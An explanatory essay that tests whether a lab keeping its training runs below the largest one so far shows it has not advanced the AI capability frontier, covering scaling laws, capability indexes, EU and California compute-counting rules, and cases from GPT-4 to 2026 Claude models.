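# Training compute and effective compute as tests of whether an AI lab has advanced the frontier

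## Why a lab might measure its restraint by the size of its training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. AI companies, regulators and researchers use it as a rough gauge of how capable a model will be, because for years the models trained with the most compute tended to be the most capable. Some AI companies, or labs, have wanted to work close to the frontier, the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, without advancing it themselves. Such a lab needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and one candidate is a rule that it never carries out a larger training run than the largest so far. The main correction to this rule replaces training compute with effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods.

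### How a model is made and used

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training, which begin with pretraining. Developers feed the model an immense body of text, and it learns to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

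Post-training then adapts the base model. The most important part here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward good answers and actions and penalise bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is correct. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

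Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes operations too, and a developer can use more of them by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers or by having it try many times. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra inference compute, although more pretraining compute still helps.

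A training run is the computation that produces one model's weights. It includes pretraining but not inference for users, and people disagree about how much of the remaining computation to count.

### Compute, loss and capability

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed. According to the same paper, training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010.

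Labs paid for that growth because of a regularity in pretraining. Researchers score a pretrained model by its loss, the average error of its text predictions, where lower is better. Plotted against training compute, loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. In its simplest form:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, k and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks by the same percentage every time compute grows by the same factor. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the removable error, and another factor of ten would remove 11% of what was left. The returns are therefore predictable, but each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute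 as the one before. Loss falls because more compute lets a lab train a model with more parameters, which can represent more patterns, and train it on more text from which to learn them. The constants apply to one training method, and a better method has a different curve.

Loss is an average over all text, and particular skills may not improve as smoothly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that loss drops by the same small amount each time model size doubles. But he said that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time.

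Measuring capability itself therefore takes tests, but an individual test stops distinguishing between strong models once they all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its general ability. It fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, which lets it estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the data. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's ECI score the most.

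The ECI scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

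The index has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field, and scores shift slightly as new results arrive. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index that includes its own benchmarks so, as *Over eight months of progress in two* notes, its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

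### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a lab that wanted to be near the frontier and worried about moving it. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in early 2021 to do safety research on large models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thought it needed such models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to learn how those methods change with scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, demonstrating it will probably require having one. The company also acknowledged that safety-motivated research could itself speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called its position a balancing act.

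Anthropic's public statements about that balance were loose. In the 2022 interview, Amodei said the company shouldn't be "trying to build models that are way bigger than other orgs are building them". He wanted it to do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. His remark about size is the closest thing on record to a rule, but he gave it as an opinion about what the lab should do, introduced with "I think". It would still have allowed Anthropic to build a model somewhat bigger than anyone else's.

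The 2023 document describes two more practices. Anthropic generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These practices limit what a lab publishes and releases, but not what it trains. If the frontier includes unreleased models, a lab can follow both practices and still advance it without telling anyone.

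Some people came away from private conversations with the impression of a much firmer commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reported the impression that Amodei had committed the company "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The essayist Gwern Branwen recalled a similar policy from a talk with Amodei in October 2022: build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only the second-best, and let somebody else move first. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* passed on an employee's remark that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claimed that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff this impression.

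These are recollections and second-hand reports. No published commitment from Anthropic matches them, and other evidence conflicts with them. One person who later joined the company remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about when to release things. A leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. When an outside observer asked in 2024 whether Anthropic had a policy of not releasing models well beyond the state of the art, the company said no. It seems that several serious people understood there to be a promise about launches, and that Anthropic never made one in public. Nobody reported a promise about training compute.

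The argument peaked in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as outperforming its peers on most common evaluations. Critics took this as an admission that Anthropic had advanced the frontier. Defenders replied that Claude 3 barely improved on versions of OpenAI's year-old GPT-4, and so had not *meaningfully* advanced anything. Neither side could settle the matter without an agreed measure, and even an explicit promise in Moskovitz's words would not have resolved it.

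Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy them. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that it still works to some extent from behind. A lab that accepts this reasoning has grounds to stay close to the frontier without advancing it, and to do so it needs to know where the frontier is.

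### The largest-run rule

Under the largest-run rule, a lab shows restraint if each of its training runs uses no more operations than the largest run that any lab, itself included, has already carried out. If the record is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab may match it but may not train at 4 × 10²⁶.

This rule sharpens Amodei's 2022 remark by replacing "way bigger" with "bigger". It differs from the promise that Moskovitz understood to have been made, which concerned the capability of launched models rather than the size of trained ones. A lab could break the rule but keep the promise by training the largest model in history and not releasing it, or keep the rule but break the promise by releasing a model of modest size that outperformed all others. Labs can also hold back on training in other ways, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in 2026.

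A lab might measure its restraint by training compute mostly because compute is a good measure. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for it, though they use it to decide which models regulators should examine, with fixed thresholds such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. Much of their reasoning also applies to a lab's restraint.

A lab can calculate training compute as a single number, from the design of the model or from records of hardware use, and 10²⁶ operations will mean the same in ten years as it does now. The phrase "meaningfully advance" has no fixed meaning, and even the ECI requires at least four benchmark results before Epoch will score a model.

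A lab also knows the size of a training run before the run starts, which may be this measure's most valuable property for a rule about restraint. For language models of the usual design, the standard estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Labs make this calculation anyway, because they have to book the chips and find the money. A model's capability becomes clear only once the model exists, and if the lab has gone too far by then, withholding the model won't undo the advance.

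Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. At those prices, nobody exceeds the record by accident. A lab that could afford a record run but forgoes it makes a real sacrifice, so its restraint is more believable than a statement of good intentions. Large runs also need many chips, often from an outside provider, which could in principle confirm how much compute a lab had used without learning how its model works.

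A lab might measure its restraint by compute because compute and capability were closely linked for a long time. Anthropic recounts that people who later founded it noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. They quantified this with scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. When the best model is usually the biggest, a lab that never trains the biggest will seldom have the best, but it can still have a model large enough for the safety research that brought it near the frontier. The link looks weaker now. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to company statements discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

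Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, because compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. The largest-run rule relies on compute more heavily, using it alone to decide whether a lab has advanced the frontier. Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily get around a compute limit, since cutting compute lowers capability, but this assumes a given architecture and training algorithm. A lab that improves its algorithms can stay under the limit and still build a more capable model.

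## What counts as one training run

The largest-run rule compares the number of operations in a lab's run with the number in the record run, so it only works if both totals include the same things. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure them. Researchers mostly agree about pretraining but disagree about the computation before, after and alongside it, which has become a large part of the total.

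### The standard estimate

The usual estimate for pretraining, six operations per parameter per token, can be written as:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is again training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. To learn from the prediction, it works backwards through the model and calculates how the error depends on each parameter and each intermediate result, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the total unless the passages of text are very long.

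A lab can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

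Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N counts only the active parameters. In the thread begun by backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters, one in eight of the total, and were initially trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. Those guesses imply 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using all 3.6 trillion parameters would give 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is eight times too high. A lab can therefore add experts, which give a model more room to store knowledge, with almost no increase in the compute counted under the rule.

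### Two legal definitions

Legislators have had to decide what else to count, because two laws now depend on the total. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk", if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

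California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

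The European threshold has stayed in place through a major revision of the law around it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes amendments that the Union adopted in May 2026 to address problems such as missing technical standards. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at MLex, reported that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

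The Commission's guidelines give the more detailed of the two definitions, though they do not bind the courts. As a general principle, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changes its parameters. Most of the disputed items are cases where that principle is hard to apply or where the Commission made an exception.

### Reinforcement learning

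Counting RL as part of a training run can change which of two runs is larger. Suppose model A has 3 × 10¹¹ active parameters and trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, so its pretraining takes 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL then takes another 5 × 10²⁵. Model B uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 1 × 10²⁵ for RL. B is the larger run by pretraining alone, but with RL included, A is larger, at 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP compared with 9 × 10²⁵ for B.

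If B holds the record when A's developer starts work, A's developer obeys the rule when only pretraining compute is counted but breaks it when all training compute is counted. If A came first, B's developer breaks the rule, but only when pretraining alone is counted. California's SB 53 threshold falls between the two models' totals, so A is a frontier model under that law and B is not, even though B had the larger pretraining run.

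Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws that justify using compute as a measure describe pretraining. Developers, often at other companies, also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean re-measuring compute each time. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model.

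That last argument is weaker now. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimated that the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used one-fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Compute for this kind of RL was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. If RL were left out today, a lab could stop pretraining just below the record and then use as much compute as it liked on RL, which has recently added more capability per operation. Anthropic seems to accept the wider definition. It has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that figure includes RL, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

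Much of RL's compute goes into writing the long attempts that the developer then scores, so anyone who includes RL must also decide whether to count that writing. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass, while learning from a token takes about six. If a developer learns from only a tenth of what its model writes, the writing accounts for about 77% of the RL compute. If both developers in the example work this way and count only the learning, A's total drops to 6.6 × 10²⁵ and B's to 8.2 × 10²⁵, so B's is larger again.

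The European Commission does not explicitly mention these practice attempts. Its general principle seems to cover them, since the model would have nothing to learn from without them. However, the Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. Epoch AI considers this a gap, because training a reward model may take millions of sample answers and the quality of its scores largely determines what the main model learns. A lab bound by a rule with this exception has a reason to put more of its budget into the reward model.

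### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write pretraining text, called synthetic data. The Commission counts the operations used to generate this text, including any that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the ten. SB 53's list does not mention synthetic data. Epoch AI leaves it out of its published estimates, which add up pretraining and post-training compute. If a lab included synthetic data in its own total and compared that total with Epoch's estimate for the record-holding model, the two figures would not cover the same operations.

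Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of synthetic data, it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI's figures. If model B had relied on synthetic data to the same degree and model A had used none, B's total would rise by 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, making B the larger run again.

| Operations counted | Model A | Model B | Larger run |
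|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | B |
| Pretraining and RL, without the written attempts | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | B |
| Pretraining and all RL | 10.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | A |
| Pretraining, all RL and B's synthetic data | 10.4 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 × 10²⁵ | B |

If the compute used to generate synthetic data is excluded, a lab can lower its training total by moving compute into data preparation. But this compute is hard to include consistently. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, this exemption would let a lab lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Models also filter and grade human writing, and the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is not obvious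 which of these steps should count as part of the training run.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student learns more from each operation than in ordinary pretraining because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, not just the one that came next in the text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta used distillation to produce the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

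Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to generate the teacher's output probabilities, and to train the student. The hardest accounting question is whether to count the teacher's training as part of the student's, because either answer has odd results.

Suppose the record is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a lab trains a teacher model that exactly matches it, then a student with another 1 × 10²⁵. If the teacher's compute counts toward the student, the student's total is 10²⁶ and the lab has broken the rule, probably with a model weaker than the one it already had. If the lab trained ten students, the teacher's full compute would be added to each one's total. The European Commission avoids these problems by excluding the training of parent models. Under the largest-run rule, this exclusion is a smaller loophole than it looks, at least within one lab, because the teacher is itself a training run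 and the rule covers it whether or not the lab releases it.

Excluding the teacher's compute matters more when the teacher belongs to someone else. A lab could then approach the capability of a record run while reporting a fraction of its compute. Imitation alone would usually leave the student a little behind the teacher, and so behind the frontier, but the lab could then improve the student with RL and overtake the teacher while its own total was still small. Counting all the compute behind every model that contributed would solve this problem, but nobody could calculate that total, because text written by older models is all over the internet and every new model trains on some of it.

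The compute the teacher uses to produce the probabilities is easier to measure, and it can exceed the compute used to train the student. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student and processes all of the student's training text, it performs 20 operations per student parameter for each token, while training the student takes six. The Commission's exception covers only the teacher's training, so its general principle seems to include this compute in the total. In practice, according to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's run.

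### Old models, failed runs and experiments

A lab can also resume pretraining on an old model instead of starting from scratch. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If each round counted as a new run, a lab facing a record of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵, train it further with the same amount a year later, and claim that it had never exceeded the record, even though the model had received 1.6 × 10²⁶ in total.

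Both laws therefore add up the compute from every round of training. The European Commission treats the large pretraining run and all later development by the same developer as part of one model, and a developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute that produced them. On this reading, several products with different names may be a single model whose total compute keeps growing.

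The cumulative count is better for the rule, but it weakens one of the rule's advantages, which is that a lab knows the size of a run before starting it. Under a cumulative count, a lab may pass the compute record during a routine update. The Commission asks developers to estimate the total before pretraining and to keep tracking it for as long as the model is in use.

Lawmakers have been more lenient with companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a large model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. These provisions determine who has regulatory duties. A lab that copied them into its own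 rule could take a record-sized model with public weights, add 30% more training, and report only the 30%.

Most of a lab's research compute never goes into a finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Denain and Wu, draws on evidence that emerged when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. Before the final run, companies pay for experiments at many scales, tests of which ideas work, and models they never release. The Commission does not count exploratory research or failed experiments, reasoning that they improve a model only through what people learn from them.

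Excluding failed experiments is reasonable when they are small, since including them would turn the rule into a cap on a lab's whole research budget, which is a different policy. Large failed runs are harder to classify. Suppose a lab trains ten full-sized candidates and keeps the best. All ten should count under the Commission's reasoning about synthetic samples, because the lab needed them all to find the best one, but only one should count under its reasoning about failed experiments. The largest-run rule counts only the biggest of the ten, so a lab could use ten times the record compute in total and still comply. A rule that ignored abandoned runs would also let a lab keep usable weights from a run it abandoned after passing the record.

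### Low-precision arithmetic

Even an operation is not quite a fixed unit, because its precision can vary. Labs long trained mostly in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, but some now use FP8, which uses only eight. FP8 is less precise but faster. Nesov puts the speedup at the usual factor of two on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, so the same machines can perform several times as many operations in FP8 in the same number of weeks.

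The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a lab that switched to FP8 could exceed the record without buying more chips. This seems right. The formula 6 · N · D has no term for precision, and a lab that uses the faster arithmetic to train a bigger model on more text has done a larger run, provided the lower precision does not impair learning. Converting FP8 operations into BF16 equivalents based on their speed would let the lab train a bigger model with each new generation of chips without raising its official total.

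Counting operations equally requires everyone to state which number format they used. Nesov had guessed that training the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FP8 operations on about 50,000 H100s. Anthropic's later statement didn't give the format, and to reconcile it with his other estimates, he had to assume, among other changes, that the company had trained in BF16 on about half as many chips.

### Thresholds and rankings

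Regulators can tolerate much of this uncertainty. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring pretraining compute was unimportant while that compute was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, compute grows 30% in a little over two months, so an error of that size would make a fixed threshold apply to models slightly early or late, which does little harm.

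The largest-run rule is more sensitive to error, because it ranks two runs that may be close together. Model A's total is only 16% above model B's, so a 30% error in either figure could reverse their order, even if everyone agreed on what to count. A lab that stays near the frontier will often face comparisons this close.

The lab could protect itself by keeping its own total, counted as broadly as possible, below the record-holder's pretraining compute alone. The choice of definition would then no longer matter. If B held the record, A's developer would have to cut its RL compute from 5 × 10²⁵ to under 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half, and somewhat further to allow for measurement error. It would also need to know B's pretraining compute.

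## Whether the largest runs produce the most capable models

Suppose a lab has settled what to count and can show that all of its training runs are smaller than the record. This is evidence of restraint only if the following argument works:

1. A model can pass the frontier only if its training run is larger than every earlier one.
2. A lab can keep all of its runs below that size.
3. So a lab that does so does not advance the frontier.

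The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is doubtful. Premise 2 is fairly safe. A record run takes a lot of planning and money, so a lab that knows roughly how large the record is can choose not to do one.

According to Premise 1, a lab can advance the frontier only with a record run. The argument doesn't require that every record run advance it. The rule is stricter than necessary if some record runs don't advance the frontier, because it forbids some models that would have done no harm. But if some smaller runs do advance the frontier, a lab can obey the rule and still make the advances it was meant to prevent.

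### When premise 1 would be true

Imagine that every lab trains its models in the same way and that more compute always gives a more capable model. Write f(C) for the capability that this shared method produces from C operations, and C_max for the size of the largest run so far. The frontier is then f(C_max), and a new model passes it when

f(C) > f(C_max), which happens exactly when C > C_max

In that world a record run is both necessary and sufficient, and the largest-run rule works perfectly.

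If one lab has a better method that needs only 1/g as much compute for the same result, its run of C operations produces a capability of f(g · C). The lab therefore passes the frontier once C exceeds C_max / g. If the record is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 3, any run above 10²⁶ FLOP is enough. Researchers often find improvements like this.

Premise 1 can also fail without any new method. If the lab with the largest run used its compute badly, the best existing model is weaker than f(C_max). A competitor using the ordinary method can then advance the frontier with a smaller run, while still obeying the rule.

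The claim that a record amount of compute is sufficient to advance the frontier fails even more easily, because a run can set a record by a trivial margin. Under the scaling law given earlier, with α at 0.05, a run 10% larger than the record reduces the removable error by about half a percent, which is too little for any benchmark to detect.

### Four kinds of model

A model either came from the largest run so far or it didn't, and it either advanced the frontier or it didn't. Few models can be placed with confidence, because labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. These placements are the most defensible:

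| | Advanced the frontier | Did not advance it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 (probably the largest) |
| Smaller run | GPT-5 (probably smaller); some Claude models of 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, best fits the rule that the largest training runs produce the most capable models. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest run known at the time, and GPT-4 was clearly the most capable model. A year later, people were still arguing about whether Claude 3 had meaningfully passed it. Anyone who formed a view of compute in those years had good reason to believe the rule.

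OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. It scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released less than three months earlier, scored 142.5, and o3, which followed in April, scored 149. GPT-4.5 was therefore 5.5 points behind the frontier at release and 12 points behind two months later. These figures come from Kaplan's December 2026 post, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For comparison, the best scores on Epoch's similar index were rising by about 14 points a year.

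The usual objection to Anthropic's scores is that it tested the models under different conditions. According to 机器之心, it ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones. This makes comparisons between the two companies' models less reliable, but it doesn't affect comparisons among GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, which are all OpenAI's. A more serious doubt is whether GPT-4.5 was the largest run by any lab, since OpenAI's competitors weren't publishing their totals either. If another lab had already done a larger run, GPT-4.5 belongs in the bottom row of the table, but it would still be a case in which a company's largest model was weaker than models on which it had probably spent less training compute.

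OpenAI had used GPT-4.5's extra compute for pretraining, while o1 and o3 had learned to reason through large-scale RL. The extra pretraining did help, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than its predecessor GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from 2024 that scored 127 on the same index. But GPT-4.5 still scored below o1 and o3.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The evidence is indirect and comes from OpenAI's published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, because it was larger. OpenAI's methods had presumably not got worse in the meantime, so if GPT-5's pretraining gave a worse result than GPT-4.5's, it probably used less compute.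 RL could in principle have made up the difference in compute, and only OpenAI knows whether it did.

GPT-5 was nevertheless better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI scores it at 150.0, slightly above the 148.75 of o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute to answer. The uncertainty range for o3-pro is 146.9 to 153.7, so GPT-5's lead over the best earlier OpenAI model may not be real. Its lead over GPT-4.5 is much larger than that uncertainty. A lab that had trained GPT-5 under the largest-run rule would probably have complied, and the dispute would have been over whether a one-point advance is meaningful.

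Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same week as GPT-4.5. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million buys about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model scored 140.5 on Anthropic's index, above GPT-4.5 but below o1. Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable conditions, so the lead over GPT-4.5 may be exaggerated, but the model's place behind o1 is fairly secure. This modest run produced a model behind the frontier, as premise 1 would predict, but the model at least matched GPT-4.5, which probably came from a much larger run.

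### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In the same note, Anthropic told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting RL. Many had taken considerably fewer.

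McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thinks compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, because much of the recent gain in capability has come from better algorithms. He added that AI systems now do part of the research on algorithms, so capabilities may improve even faster without much growth in training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its internal research.

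If Kaplan is right, a lab also gives up much less by following the rule than it seemed to. Forgoing a record run is a real sacrifice only if the run would have produced capability that the lab couldn't get less expensively. A company that can stay at the frontier with 10²⁶ operations gives up very little by promising not to exceed several times that number.

The disclosure counts against premise 1 only if someone had already done a training run larger than 10²⁶ operations. That number is a legal threshold in California and is unrelated to the record for the largest run. But outside estimates from 2025 put a few runs at other companies well above it, so some Claude models very probably advanced the frontier with less compute than the record.

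The figure is probably accurate, although Anthropic had some reason to present itself as efficient. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it hurt the company competitively, and people seldom invent a fact to bring more of their own products under regulation. He used the figure to support lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, a change he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

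The word "most" in the statement also leaves room for exceptions, which may be the best models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the thread begun by backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably also used more than that, and suggests that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 used less. If he is right, the strongest Claude models may still have come from very large runs, and premise 1 could still hold for the most capable models.

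The statement covers only released models, and Anthropic has better unreleased ones. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model, scores 179.4. Three internal models from August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The frontier includes unreleased models, so the model that defines it may well be one for which Anthropic has disclosed no compute figure. Nesov guesses that the strongest of the three is a new pretraining run with better methods rather than a bigger model. If so, that would be further evidence against premise 1.

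It is also unclear which frontier the models advanced, because a model can set a record on one capability index without setting one on another. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in mid-September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's index, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, below Opus 5.5's 177.4 from September. Both indexes give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but their scores have since diverged, and Fable 5.2 gets 174 on one and 179.4 on the other.

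Comparing Anthropic's models with each other may be a cleaner test than the 10²⁶ figure. 机器之心 describes the pretrained models behind Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as increasing in size in that order. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, a month after Fable 5.1 scored 174.6. If Nesov is right that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, Fable 5.1 was presumably the same size, and a smaller model outscored it within a month. Nesov attributes the strength of Opus 5.5 to new pretraining methods, which he thinks are worth about three times the compute. But the smaller model didn't necessarily take less compute to train, since Anthropic could have trained Opus 5.5 on more text. The company has not published total training compute for either model.

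### What compute still predicts

Defenders of compute can accept all of these cases and reply that the link between compute and capability holds where one would expect it to, over longer periods and between models trained by the same methods.

There is good evidence that larger runs produce more capable models when methods are similar. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points with a larger run and a broadly similar approach. Fable 5.2, which has the larger pretrained model, beats Opus 5.5 by two points. A lab choosing between a small and a large model to train next month with its current methods can be confident that the large one will be better.

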